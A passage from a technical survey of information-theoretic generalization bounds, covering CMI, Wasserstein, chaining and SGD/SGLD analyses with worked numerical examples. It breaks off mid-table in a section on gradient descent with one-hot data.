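In the earlier example of lines with slopes between −1 and 1, absolute loss |y − wx| and a Student-t feature x, no σ satisfies the uniform sub-Gaussian condition. If the algorithm now chooses from all these slopes the one with the smallest training risk, I(S;W) is also infinite for continuous data.

The training risk is a convex, piecewise linear function of w with corners at the ratios y_i/x_i, so it has a minimum at one of these ratios or at −1 or 1. Given the supersample, the output therefore has at most 2n + 2 possible values, and the CMI is at most ln(2n + 2), which is 9.90 for n = 10,000. Subtracting |y| from the loss leaves a value between −|x| and |x|, so Δ(z_1,z_2) = |x_1| + |x_2| is valid and E[Δ²] is at most 12. The bound on |gen| is then 0.154.

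If the slopes are unbounded, the theorem gives no bound. For the squared loss, the difference between the losses on two examples contains the term w²(x_1² − x_2²), which is unbounded in w whenever |x_1| and |x_2| differ, so no finite Δ exists. Subtracting a function of the example cannot help, because the term depends on w. The absolute loss has the same problem.

The proof needs a supremum only over the hypotheses that the algorithm can return from the given supersample, not over the whole hypothesis space. A deterministic algorithm can return at most 2^n of them. In the earlier least-squares problem with normal data, the resulting second moment is finite when there are at least five examples. The bound still does not shrink as n grows, because all the coins can be recovered from the slope, so the CMI is n log 2.

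### Squared loss, hinge loss and unbounded parameters

Steinke and Zakynthinou apply the theorem to the squared loss (f_w(x) − y)², where every f_w is Lipschitz in x with constant c and f_w(0) = 0. The loss is then at most 2c²‖x‖² + 2y², which gives

E[Δ²] ≤ 32·E[c⁴‖X‖⁴ + Y⁴].

Finite fourth moments of the features and labels are enough. The requirement on the labels is weaker if we first subtract y² from the loss, which leaves f_w(x)² − 2f_w(x)y. The absolute value of this difference is at most c²‖x‖² + 2c‖x‖|y|, so if the noise in y is independent of x, the noise needs only a finite variance.

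The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w,x⟩), which support vector machines use, grows only linearly. For weights of norm at most c, we can take Δ = c‖y_1x_1 − y_2x_2‖. Then E[Δ²] is 2c² times the sum of the variances of the coordinates of yx, so finite second moments are enough.

This sum grows with the dimension because of the supremum. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 classifiers with weights of norm at most 3, now with hinge loss, the bound is 0.158√d for d features. With 100 features it is 1.58, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound stays at 0.112.

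In both applications the paper bounds the average absolute difference between training and population risk, but the printed formulas omit the log 2 that the general theorem adds to the CMI. The log 2 is necessary because an algorithm that ignores its data has zero CMI, yet its training risk still differs from its population risk on most training sets.

For unbounded parameters, the paper assumes that |l(w,z_1) − l(w,z_2)| ≤ Ψ(w)·Δ(z_1,z_2) for some positive function Ψ. Dividing the loss by Ψ(w) gives a new loss that satisfies the old condition, and the CMI does not change, because it does not involve the loss. If K is the largest value that I(W;U) takes for any supersample, then

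P(|L_S(W) − L_μ(W)| ≥ εΨ(W)) ≤ (3K + log 3)·E[Δ²]/(ε²n).

For linear regression with squared loss, Ψ(w) = 2(‖w‖² + 1) is valid, and for the hinge loss Ψ(w) = ‖w‖. The permitted error therefore grows with the weights that the algorithm actually returned. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the paper's intermediate step into a bound on gen:

|gen| ≤ √(E[Ψ(W)²]·(3K + log 3)·E[Δ²]/n).

For the squared loss this requires finite fourth moments of the weights and of the data, but no limit on the weights.

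### Using only the learned hypothesis

The supremum disappears if the analysis keeps only the loss difference at the learned hypothesis, which is a single number, X_i = D_i(W). The output and the pair determine X_i, so I(X_i;U_i) is at most the information that the output carries about U_i given the pair.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, prove that

|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2(E[X_i²] + |E[ε_iX_i]|)·I(X_i;U_i))

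if the loss difference between any two examples lies in [−1,1] for every hypothesis. The loss itself may be unbounded. For example, a loss that is Lipschitz in the data has bounded differences if the data are bounded. Their proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to log(1 + tε_iX_i). If the coin is independent of X_i, the average of 1 + tε_iX_i is exactly 1, so the logarithmic term vanishes. The function exists only where tε_iX_i is above −1, which is why the loss difference must be bounded.

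To cover unbounded differences, Wang and Mao cut X_i off at a level C and bound the rest by Hölder's inequality. With C = 0 the result is

|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ‖X_i‖_β·‖ρ_i − 1‖_α, where 1/α + 1/β = 1.

Let ρ_i be the ratio between the joint density of X_i and U_i and the product of their marginals. Loss differences need only a finite moment of order β > 1, so the result covers losses without a finite variance. Earlier, the norm of the density ratio was the large factor in Hölder's inequality and reached 63,000 for a million hypotheses. Here U_i is a fair coin, so ρ_i is at most 2 and ‖ρ_i − 1‖_α is at most 1 for every α. The remaining difficulty is bounding the moment of X_i.

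When β = 2, mutual information can replace the stronger measure of dependence. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, uses the inequality

(E[ε_iX_i])² ≤ 2E[X_i²]·I(X_i;U_i),

which requires only that X_i has a finite second moment. To prove it, let θ(x) be the average of ε_i given X_i = x. A coin whose two sides have probabilities (1 + θ)/2 and (1 − θ)/2 has an entropy at least θ²/2 below log 2, so I(X_i;U_i) ≥ E[θ(X_i)²]/2. Since E[ε_iX_i] = E[θ(X_i)X_i], the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality completes the proof. Averaging over the pairs gives

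|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2E[X_i²]·I(X_i;U_i)).

This bound is never larger than Steinke and Zakynthinou's, because X_i² is at most Δ² and the terms I(X_i;U_i) sum to at most the CMI. But X_i contains the training loss, so a condition on its second moment restricts the algorithm as well as the data. Yueksel also points out that the average of √E[X_i²] bounds |gen| without any information term. Since I(X_i;U_i) is at most log 2, the bound with the information term can exceed this average by at most 18%, and it is much smaller only when the loss differences reveal very little about the coins.

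The earlier least-squares problem, with noise variance s², is such a case. The second moment of X_i is finite from five examples on and close to 4s⁴ for large n. The training loss and the ghost loss are then nearly independent and behave like s²(1 − 1/n) and s²(1 + 1/n) times chi-squared variables with one degree of freedom. Comparing the densities of x and −x shows that θ(x) is about x/(2ns²), so I(X_i;U_i) is about 1/(2n²). The bound is therefore about

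√(2 × 4s⁴ × 1/(2n²)) = 2s²/n,

which matches gen to leading order. With 100 examples the loss differences carry about 0.005 nats about the coins in total, while the slope carries 69.

Heavy-tailed data still make the bound large when the algorithm selects extreme values. The table covers the earlier algorithm, which picks the largest of a million Pareto variables with index 3, using one training example.

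| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Lugosi and Neu, with mutual information | about 1,200 |
| Oscillation Δ, with CMI | 241 |
| Second moment of X_i, with I(X_i;U_i) | 191 |
| Second moment of X_i, without information | 162 |
| True value of gen | 134 |

If the Pareto index is 2 or less, all four bounds are infinite, and only Wang and Mao's version with β below the index remains.

### Loss entropy

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Information-Theoretic Generalization*, prove a bound that holds with high probability and contains the observed loss differences instead of their moments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ghost risk exceeds the training risk by at most

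√((2/n) Σ_i X_i²)·√((H + C)/n),

where C = (1/λ)log(1/δ) + log(2/δ) and H is the Rényi entropy of order 1 − λ of the whole list (X_1, ..., X_n), for any λ between 0 and 1. For small λ this is close to the ordinary entropy. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the coins for each possible list and then a union bound over roughly e^H typical lists.

The bound requires the loss to take finitely many values, but it sets no limit on the size of the loss and needs no moment condition. It controls only the gap between the training risk and the ghost risk. If the loss has heavy tails, the ghost risk can be far from the population risk, and bounding that difference again requires a moment condition.

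The entropy also includes randomness unrelated to the coins. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training set and misclassifies 5% of fresh examples. Then X_i is 0 with probability 0.95 and 1 or −1 with probability 0.025 each, so its entropy is 0.233 nats. If the pairs behave independently and n is large, the second-moment bound is about √(2 × 0.05 × 0.233), or 0.153. Only 0.05·log 2, or 0.035 nats, of the entropy comes from the coins, and using this value instead lowers the bound to 0.059. Wang and Mao's bound for zero training loss, I(X_i;U_i)/log 2, gives exactly 0.05, which is the true generalisation gap.

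### Exact formulas

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, replace the square root with a function that fits the coin exactly. For two probabilities p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, let

d(p,q) = ½kl(p||m) + ½kl(q||m),

where kl is the relative entropy between two coins with the given probabilities of heads. Let L_i be the loss on the first example of pair i. This is a training loss if U_i = 0 and a ghost loss if U_i = 1. If the loss lies in [0,1], then

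d(expected training risk, expected population risk) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i I(L_i;U_i).

For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the two sides are equal if the algorithm treats its examples symmetrically. If the training risk is also, on average, no higher than the population risk, inverting d recovers the population risk. For the classifier above, I(L_i;U_i) is 0.0176 nats, and inverting d at a training risk of zero gives a population risk of 0.05.

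For other losses between 0 and 1, the method randomly rounds each loss to 1 with probability equal to the loss, and otherwise to 0. This preserves both risks, so the formula stays exact. The method rounds an unbounded loss to a neighbouring whole number in the same way. The expected value of a non-negative whole number is the sum over j ≥ 1 of the probability that it is at least j, so the method applies the formula to each threshold j and adds up the results.

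The unbounded version needs a finite risk but does not need an exponential moment. It also requires that, for every j, training losses reach j no more often than fresh losses do. Without this condition, d has one solution above the training probability and one below, and the formula does not determine which is right. The paper acknowledges that the condition is much stricter than requiring a lower average training risk and may fail in practice.

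The formula is exact because, for a 0–1 loss, I(L_i;U_i) is a function of the training and population risks, so we can solve for the population risk from I(L_i;U_i) and the training risk. But estimating I(L_i;U_i) requires ghost examples, which already give a direct estimate of the population risk. The formula becomes a guarantee only when a separate argument bounds I(L_i;U_i) from above.

In experiments with a linear classifier, a small image network and a fine-tuned ResNet-50, the bound tracked the measured gap. The continuous loss was cross-entropy clipped to [0,1], so these experiments do not test the unbounded version.

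### More ghosts per example

Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, draw a supersample of n + m examples and train on n of them, chosen at random. U now denotes this choice. Their general theorem uses the CGF of the ghost risk minus the training risk for a given supersample, in place of Hoeffding's lemma. It requires the average of this CGF over supersamples to be finite for some positive λ.

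They calculate the CGF's bound only for losses whose oscillation |l(w,z) − l(w,z')| is at most a constant Δ for all hypotheses and examples. Their bound for a single block of examples is then

gen ≤ Δ√(c·(n + m)/(2nm)·I(W;U|Z̃)),

where c is close to 1 if n or m is large and both are at least 2. Liu and colleagues likewise assume a bounded loss when they apply their change-of-measure inequalities to the supersample.

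If the hypothesis space is finite, then as the number of ghosts m grows, the information tends to I(S;W) and the bound tends to Δ√(I(S;W)/(2n)), the 2017 bound for a loss with range Δ. Enough ghosts therefore remove the factor of 2 that the paired supersample introduces. But the cap on the information, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose n examples from n + m, grows without limit as m increases.

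Using a single ghost example gives the smallest cap on the information, log(n + 1), but the bound can then fail to shrink as n grows. Suppose each data point is 0 or 1, with probability 0.4 of a 1, and the algorithm returns the average of its training data under squared loss. Given all n + 1 examples, the average shows whether the one left out of training is a 0 or a 1, which is about 0.67 nats of information for every large n. The bound therefore tends to 0.58, while gen is 0.48/n.

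## What structure must the hypothesis space have?

The 2017 theorem requires only that the hypothesis space be measurable. It does not use distances between hypotheses, so two almost identical hypotheses count as entirely different, and the mutual information between an algorithm's output and the data can be infinite even when the output varies continuously with the data. Bounds that use more structure can avoid this.

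### Countable and quantised spaces

If there are countably many hypotheses, the information is at most the entropy of the output, and the theorem becomes

|gen| ≤ √(2σ²H(W)/n).

The list of hypotheses may be infinite. If an algorithm returns the j-th model on an infinite list with probability 2^(−j), the entropy of the returned model is H(W) = 2 log 2, the same as for four equally likely models. Xu and Raginsky point out that when the algorithm minimises the training risk, the same bound also limits its expected excess risk over the best hypothesis, because its expected training risk is at most the smallest population risk.

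A bounded set in d dimensions becomes finite if we round its points to a grid. The algorithm itself does not have to round anything, because the rounding is only a step in the proof. The rounding bound of Xu and Raginsky covers only the rounded hypothesis, but it extends to the original hypothesis w if the loss is Lipschitz in w. If the Lipschitz constant is L and rounding moves w by at most r, the population and training risks each change by at most Lr, so gen changes by at most 2Lr.

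The insurer predicts a claim with a number between 0 and 10, using absolute loss and 10,000 past claims, and the claims have infinite variance. With 1,000 possible predictions, |gen| was at most 0.186. If the insurer may instead return any number in the interval, rounding it to the nearest of 1,000 evenly spaced values moves it by at most 0.005. This changes the expected loss and the average loss on past claims by at most 0.005 each, so |gen| is at most 0.186 + 0.01 = 0.196. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the bound on the information, and with 10,000 values the bound on |gen| rises to 0.216.

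The 0–1 loss jumps when a cut-off crosses a patient's marker level, so it has no Lipschitz constant in the cut-off. For classification, Xu and Raginsky build the finite set of hypotheses from the data. Suppose the hospital splits its 10,000 records in half. The 5,000 marker levels in the first half divide the line into at most 5,001 intervals, and cut-offs within one interval classify every patient in that half identically. The hospital keeps one cut-off per interval and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the second half.

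Given the first half, the chosen cut-off carries at most log 5,001, or 8.52 nats, of information about the second half. The population risk therefore exceeds the risk on the second half by at most 0.029 on average. For a class with VC dimension V and halves of size n_1 and n_2, the bound on this average gap is √(V log(n_1 + 1)/(2n_2)). Discarding the other cut-offs adds at most a constant times √(V/n_1) to the risk.

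### Losses that are Lipschitz in the hypothesis

A Lipschitz condition in w also gives a bound without any rounding. For a fixed example z, compare the average of l(·,z) under the output's own distribution P_W with its average under P_{W|Z_i=z}, the output's distribution when the i-th example is z. The duality formula for the Wasserstein distance W_1 limits the difference to L times the distance between the two distributions. Averaging over the examples gives

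|gen| ≤ (L/n) Σ_i E[W_1(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W)].

*An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* proves this for algorithms that treat all examples alike, and *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* extends it to algorithms that depend on the order of the examples. The bound needs no tail condition on the loss, and the constant L may depend on the example as long as L(Z_i) stays inside the expectation.

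For the sample mean of normal data with absolute loss, this bound is almost exact. With variance 1 and n = 100, it is 0.00799, while gen is 0.00798. The corresponding bound on distances between examples was ten times larger. The sample mean stays close to the true mean and most examples lie much further away, so the loss |w − z| is nearly linear in w over the range where W varies, and its slope has the sign that the bound assumes.

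*Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* averages the n distributions P_{W|Z_i=z} before measuring the distance, which is better if the algorithm treats its examples differently. Suppose the data are two fair coin flips, each 1 or −1, and the algorithm returns Z_1 − Z_2. Conditioning on either flip moves the output's distribution by an average distance of 1, so the bound for separate examples is L. But for the same z, the two flips shift the distribution in opposite directions, and the average of the two conditional distributions is the output's own distribution. The averaged bound is therefore zero, which is the true value of gen.

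The discrete metric, which puts all different hypotheses at distance 1, again turns W_1 into the total variation distance TV. For a loss with values in [a,b], the bound becomes

|gen| ≤ ((b − a)/n) Σ_i E[TV(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W)].

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), turns this into the individual-sample bound with σ = (b − a)/2. So the mutual-information bound for bounded losses corresponds to a hypothesis space without geometry. When the relative entropy D exceeds about 1.6, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), is sharper, and it keeps the bound at most b − a even when the information is infinite.

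### Does the Wasserstein bound shrink with n?

Lugosi and Neu object that it is unclear whether such bounds decrease as n grows. Whether they do depends on the version of the bound and the dimension.

An older version of the bound compares P_W with the output's distribution given the whole training set, and it may not shrink as n grows. In the earlier example, the data are normal in the plane and the algorithm returns the direction of the average example. The loss −⟨w,z⟩ is Lipschitz in w with constant ‖z‖. Given the data, the output is a single point, while P_W is uniform on the circle, so the distance between them is 4/π. Multiplying this by the average of ‖z‖ gives a bound of 1.60 for every n, although gen is √(π/(2n)).

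The single-example bound is much tighter here. For large n, the distance between P_{W|Z_i=z} and the uniform distribution is about √(π/8)·‖z‖/√n. Multiplying by ‖z‖ and averaging gives √(π/(2n)), which is the true gap to leading order.

In a bounded space of fixed dimension, the single-example bound always shrinks. Suppose the hypotheses lie in a ball of radius B in d dimensions. Round the output to a grid with error r. The rounded output carries at most d log(2B√d/r) nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits its average total variation distance. No two points of the ball are more than 2B apart, so the average Wasserstein distance is at most

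2r + 2B√(d log(2B√d/r)/(2n)).

With r = B/√n, this is of order B√(d log(dn)/n) for every algorithm.

The objection holds if the dimension grows with n. Suppose the data are n fair coin flips and the algorithm returns a different one of 2^n mutually orthogonal unit vectors for each possible training set. Knowing one flip rules out half of the vectors, so the Wasserstein distance is √2/2 and the bound is 0.71L for every n. But because each data point has only two possible values, the gap for a loss that is L-Lipschitz in w cannot exceed about 0.56L/√n.

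### Chaining

The rounding argument uses a fine grid and weights the information in every digit of w by the full scale of the loss, although the fine digits barely affect the loss. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) instead weights the information in each digit by how much that digit affects the loss. It adapts chaining, a method from probability theory that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1930s.

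Write X_w for L_μ(w) − L_S(w). The condition is that its increments are sub-Gaussian:

log E exp(λ(X_w − X_v)) ≤ λ²d(w,v)²/2 for all λ ≥ 0,

where d is a metric on the hypothesis space. If l(w,z) and l(v,z) differ by at most M for every z, the condition holds for this pair with d(w,v) = M/√n. Only differences between hypotheses need light tails.

For each whole number k from some starting value, we divide the space into cells of radius at most 2^(−k), so that each partition subdivides the one before. We choose a representative point in every cell, and let [W]_k be the cell that contains the output W. If we start at a fixed point and move to the representative of [W]_k for each k in turn, we reach W in the limit. The starting point does not depend on the data, so it contributes nothing to gen.

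The step at level k covers a distance of at most 3·2^(−k), and the cell [W]_k determines it. By Russo and Zou's selection bound, it contributes at most 3·2^(−k)·√(2I([W]_k;S)). Adding up the steps gives

gen ≤ 3√2 Σ_k 2^(−k) √I([W]_k;S).

As k grows, I([W]_k;S) tends to I(S;W), which may be infinite. In a bounded d-dimensional space, however, the number of cells grows like 2^(kd), so the information grows at most linearly in k. The factor 2^(−k) shrinks much faster than the information grows, so the sum is finite for every algorithm. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in w on a ball of radius B, the sum is at most a constant times LB√(d/n), without the logarithm of n that comes from rounding at a single scale.

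For the insurer, we can halve the interval from 0 to 10 repeatedly and use the midpoints as representatives. The j-th step has length 5/2^j and involves at most j log 2 nats of information. For any claim z, the increment |w − z| − |v − z| lies between −|w − v| and |w − v|. The steps' contributions add up to a bound of 7.93/√n, or 0.079 for 10,000 claims, compared with 0.196 from a single grid. If the insurer minimises the training loss, its expected loss on a new claim is within 0.079 of the lowest achievable by any prediction in this range.

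Asadi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single training example and the earlier algorithm on the circle, which returns the best direction with probability ε and a random one otherwise. They divide the circle into 2, 4, 8 and more equal arcs, with levels numbered from k = −1. At ε = 1, the mutual information between the training example and the level-k arc containing the output is (k + 2) log 2 nats, and the theorem's sum over levels is 19.04. The table compares their results with the Wasserstein bound, which is 1.60ε.

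| ε | gen | Wasserstein bound | Chained bound | Bound with I(S;W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.253 | 1.596 | 19.04 | infinite |
| 1/20 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 1.10 | infinite |
| 1/100 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.236 | infinite |
| 1/400 | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | 0.061 | infinite |

The classical chaining bound does not depend on the algorithm, so it is 19.04 in every row. The chained bound falls almost in proportion to ε, but it is 15 to 20 times the gap. The Wasserstein bound is much closer to the gap.

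With more examples, the individual-sample bound is also close. For the algorithm that always returns the best direction, I(W;Z_i) is about π/(4n), so with σ = 1 the bound √(2I(W;Z_i)) is √(π/(2n)) to leading order. Bu and colleagues found the same ordering when they computed both bounds numerically. Chaining is more useful when the conditional distributions of the output are unknown, because the number of cells alone bounds each term.

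Partial knowledge of the algorithm also helps. Suppose the output lies in a subset T_1 with probability α, as when training tends to find solutions with small weights. Let N_1 and N_2 be the numbers of balls of radius 2^(−k) needed to cover T_1 and the rest of the space, and let H(α) be the entropy of a coin with probability α. Asadi and colleagues replace the square root of log N, the usual term in classical chaining, with

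√(α log N_1 + (1 − α) log N_2 + H(α)).

If α is close to 1, the size of the rest of the space matters little.

Zhou and colleagues replace the cells with random approximations of the output, which removes the need for a bounded space. Zhang and colleagues use the same sum over scales for sub-Weibull increments.

### Smoothing the hypothesis

Lugosi and Neu add noise to the two output distributions before comparing them. Let D_s(P||Q) be the relative entropy between P and Q after adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. Two single points at distance r have infinite relative entropy without noise, but r²/(2s²) with it. Relative entropy is convex, so averaging this formula over the pairing of P and Q that defines the Wasserstein distance W_2 gives

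D_s(P||Q) ≤ W_2(P,Q)²/(2s²).

The loss must then change little when w is perturbed. Let f be a function of w and f̃ its average after adding the noise. The smoothed distributions determine the average of f̃, and the remainder f − f̃ is at most s√d times the largest slope of f. Smoothing the remainder leaves a smaller one that depends on second derivatives, and so on. If the centred loss l(w,z) − L_μ(w) and all its directional derivatives of every order are at most β, the total is at most

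β(1 + s√d + (s√d)² + ...),

which equals 2β for s = 1/(2√d). With their general theorem this gives

|gen| ≤ √(32β²d·E[W_2(P_{W|S},P_W)²]/n).

Lugosi and Neu give the factor as 8βd, but it should be 32β²d. Doubling the loss doubles the generalisation error, so the factor must contain β², and their lemmas give the constant 32.

Unlike the older Wasserstein bound, this one compares P_W with the distribution of W given the whole training set and still shrinks like 1/√n. However, it requires the loss to have infinitely many bounded derivatives, and it has a factor of √d. Lugosi and Neu conjecture that a more careful analysis could relax both.

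The derivatives seem to be the easier of the two. On a ball, chaining already gives the rate √(d/n) from a single derivative. A Taylor expansion gives another partial answer. For each training set, pair W in the best way with a W' that has distribution P_W and is therefore independent of S. The average of L_μ(W') − L_S(W') is zero, so we can expand this difference around W'. If the loss is smooth in w with constant M, then

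|gen| ≤ G√(E[W_2²]/n) + M·E[W_2²],

where W_2 is again the distance between P_{W|S} and P_W, and G² is the variance of the gradient in w, added over the coordinates and averaged over W'. The first term needs neither higher derivatives nor a separate factor of the dimension. The second does not shrink with n unless W_2 does. For the sample mean with squared loss, the quadratic parts of the two risks cancel, so the second term is zero. The bound is then 2√2·vd/n, against a true gap of 2vd/n.

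The dependence on dimension cannot be removed entirely. Let each example be a vector of d independent random signs z_j, let the hypotheses lie in the unit ball, and let the loss be (z_1w_1² + ... + z_dw_d²)/2. The loss, its slope and its second derivatives are at most 1 in size, and all higher derivatives are zero. The hypothesis with the lowest training loss puts all its weight on the coordinate with the lowest average sign, and gen is about √(log d/(2n)), which grows with d. So no bound that depends only on n, W_2 and the derivatives can hold for all such losses. For losses linear in w, the second-order term is zero and the Taylor bound has no separate factor of d.

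### Bounded gradients in noisy training

Most modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss on a few examples. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace to Bayesian inference, adds normal noise to every step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t ∇l(W_{t−1}, Z_{U_t}) + s_t ξ_t.

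Here η_t is the step size, U_t is the index of the example used at step t, ξ_t is a standard normal vector and s_t sets the size of the noise. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, first bounded the mutual information for such methods by adding up each step's contribution. Their argument covers the whole path of the weights, so the output may be the last iterate, the average of all iterates or any other function of the path.

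Bu and colleagues apply the idea to one example at a time. Suppose the order in which the examples are used does not depend on their values. Then, given the path so far, a step adds information about Z_i only if it uses Z_i. If g is the gradient at such a step, the information the step adds is at most the entropy of −η_t g + s_t ξ_t, given the path, minus the entropy of the noise s_t ξ_t.

The gradient condition enters here. If ‖g‖ ≤ L for all weights and examples, the average squared length of the noisy step is at most η_t²L² + ds_t². Among all distributions with a given average squared length, a normal one has the largest entropy. The step therefore adds at most

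(d/2) log(1 + η_t²L²/(ds_t²)) ≤ η_t²L²/(2s_t²)

nats. The dimension drops out in the last expression. If T_i is the set of steps that use example i, the bound on gen is

|gen| ≤ (σ/n) Σ_i √(Σ_{t in T_i} η_t²L²/s_t²),

averaged over the random order of the examples. Pensia and colleagues obtain √((σ²/n) Σ_t η_t²L²/s_t²), where the sum runs over all steps.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the algorithm makes ten passes over 10,000 examples with η_t = 1/t and s_t² = η_t. The bound of Pensia and colleagues is 0.0174, and the individual-sample bound is 0.0136. The noise is large enough that, without gradients, it would move every weight by a standard deviation of about 3.5. Bu and colleagues note that typical uses set s_t² to 2η_t divided by a number of order n, and the bound then does not decrease with n. If that number is n itself, the individual-sample bound rises from 0.0136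 to 0.96, close to the maximum possible loss of 1.

The noise must also have a component in every direction in which the gradient varies between examples. Otherwise the information is infinite, as it is for plain SGD.

The derivation does not need the uniform limit L on the gradient's length, because it uses only the average squared length. Adding a constant vector to a random vector does not change its entropy, so the variance of the gradient, given the path, can replace L². If every example gives the same gradient, the step carries no information about which example the algorithm used, however large the gradient is.

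### Plain stochastic gradient descent

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) covers SGD without noise by adding noise only in the analysis. Its bound depends on the variance of the gradients, the smoothness of the objective along SGD's path, and the sensitivity of the loss to perturbations of the final weights.

A simplified case shows where each of these enters. Let SGD make one pass over n examples with step size 1/n, and let the loss be smooth in w with constant M. At each step we add virtual noise of variance s²/n per coordinate, which adds a total variance of s² per coordinate to the final weights. Let V be an upper bound on the variance of the gradient over examples at fixed weights.

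The gradient belongs to the true weights, but the analysis conditions only on the blurred ones. This uncertainty adds at most M² times the average squared size of the blur so far. Adding up the steps, the information in the blurred output is at most V/(2s²) + M²d/4. Removing the blur changes the population risk and the training risk by at most Mds²/2 each, so

gen ≤ √(σ²(V/s² + M²d/2)/n) + Mds².

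A larger s lowers the first term and raises the second. With V = M = 1, d = 10 and σ = 1/2, the best s gives a bound of 0.120 for 10,000 examples and 0.026 for a million. The bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3), because s must tend to zero as n grows. Lugosi and Neu combine their smoothing theorem with the analysis of Neu and colleagues, so that the noise can stay constant and the rate improves to √(d/n), but only for losses with infinitely many bounded derivatives.

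*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) attributes the smoothness term in the bound of Neu and colleagues to a mismatch between two independent noise processes in the proof. Its own bound has one term for the dispersion of the gradients and a second for the sensitivity of the final weights. If perturbing the final weights does not lower the population risk, the second term depends only on the training risk, so a flat minimum of the training loss tightens the bound.

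Later papers tend to keep the sub-Gaussian loss and relax the condition on gradients. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) studies SGLD for diffusion models. Its bound contains the average gradient norm during training, which can be measured. In its experiments, this average was at least ten times larger than the observed generalisation gap, and the paper suggests that the unknown sub-Gaussian constant may be one reason.

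*Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) bounds gen for SGD without noise by gradient norms averaged over the output distribution. It assumes that the distribution of the weights does not become singular too fast, meaning that the gradient of its log-density relative to a normal reference distribution grows at most linearly in ‖w‖. This condition constrains the algorithm rather than the loss, and it is hard to check in practice.

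*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) continues the virtual-noise approach and again assumes a sub-Gaussian loss. In probability theory, a quantity is "predictable" if the earlier steps determine it, so the noise can adapt to the path SGD takes.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) lets the auxiliary path in the analysis depend on the training data. For convex, Lipschitz and bounded problems it obtains a bound without any information term:

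gen ≤ (2L/n) Σ_i E‖W − E[W | Z_{−i}]‖,

where Z_{−i} stands for all examples except the i-th. This inequality also has a short direct proof. The average E[W | Z_{−i}] does not depend on Z_i, so its expected loss is the same on Z_i as on a fresh example. Replacing W by this average changes each of the two losses by at most L times the distance between them. The proof uses the Lipschitz condition in w and requires the average to be a valid hypothesis, but it does not use the convexity of the loss. For the sample mean with absolute loss, the bound is about twice the true gap.

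## Are convexity, Lipschitz continuity and boundedness enough?

Gradient methods have a classical theory for losses that are convex and Lipschitz in the hypothesis. In this setting, the tail conditions all hold, and good algorithms don't need more data in higher dimensions. But bounds based on mutual information can stay constant as the number of examples grows.

### Stochastic convex optimisation

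In stochastic convex optimisation, the hypotheses form a convex set in d dimensions, the loss l(w,z) is convex in the hypothesis w for every example z, and the goal is to make the population risk small. In the best-known class of these problems, the loss is also L-Lipschitz in w, and every hypothesis has length at most R.

As shown earlier, subtracting l(0,z) from such a loss makes σ = LR valid for any data distribution, and Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, obtain

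|gen| ≤ LR√(2I(S;W)/n) and |gen| ≤ LR√(8·CMI/n).

Gradient descent on the training risk is one of several algorithms that reach an excess risk of order LR/√n in any dimension, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. If it takes n² steps of size R/(Ln^(3/2)), a stability argument gives gen ≤ 8LR/√n, and the training risk ends within about LR/(2√n) of its minimum.

There were good reasons to expect information-theoretic bounds to match this rate. Some minimisers of the training risk overfit badly unless n is at least of order d, so a bound that covers all hypotheses at once cannot explain why gradient descent succeeds. An explanation has to depend on the algorithm, as information-theoretic bounds do. Haghifam and colleagues also give an algorithm in this class for which both bounds are within a factor of two of the gap.

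### Gradient descent on one-hot data

Haghifam and colleagues construct a problem where gradient descent generalises well but the bounds fail. Each example is a vector of d = 2n² coordinates, with a 1 in a uniformly chosen coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The hypothesis space is the unit ball and the loss is −⟨w,z⟩, so L = R = 1.

The gradient of the training risk is −z̄ everywhere, where z̄ is the average training example. Gradient descent therefore moves from zero straight along z̄ until it reaches the edge of the ball. Because z̄ has length at least 1/√n, n² steps of size n^(−3/2) are always enough to get there, so gradient descent returns z̄/‖z̄‖.

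If the n training examples are all different, the output is 1/√n in their n coordinates and zero elsewhere. Each training example then has loss −1/√n. A fresh example almost always has its 1 in another coordinate and has loss zero, so gen is about 1/√n.

In each pair of the supersample, the output is non-zero at the training example's coordinate. It is zero at the ghost's coordinate unless the ghost equals one of the n training examples, which has probability at most n/d = 1/(2n). Otherwise, the output determines which example the algorithm used. Each pair therefore contributes at least (1 − 1/(2n)) log 2 nats to the CMI, which lies between (n − ½) log 2 and its maximum, n log 2.

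I(S;W) is larger still, because the output also shows which of the 2n² coordinates occurred in training. It is about n(1 + log 2n).

| n | d | gen | CMI bound | Bound with I(S;W) |
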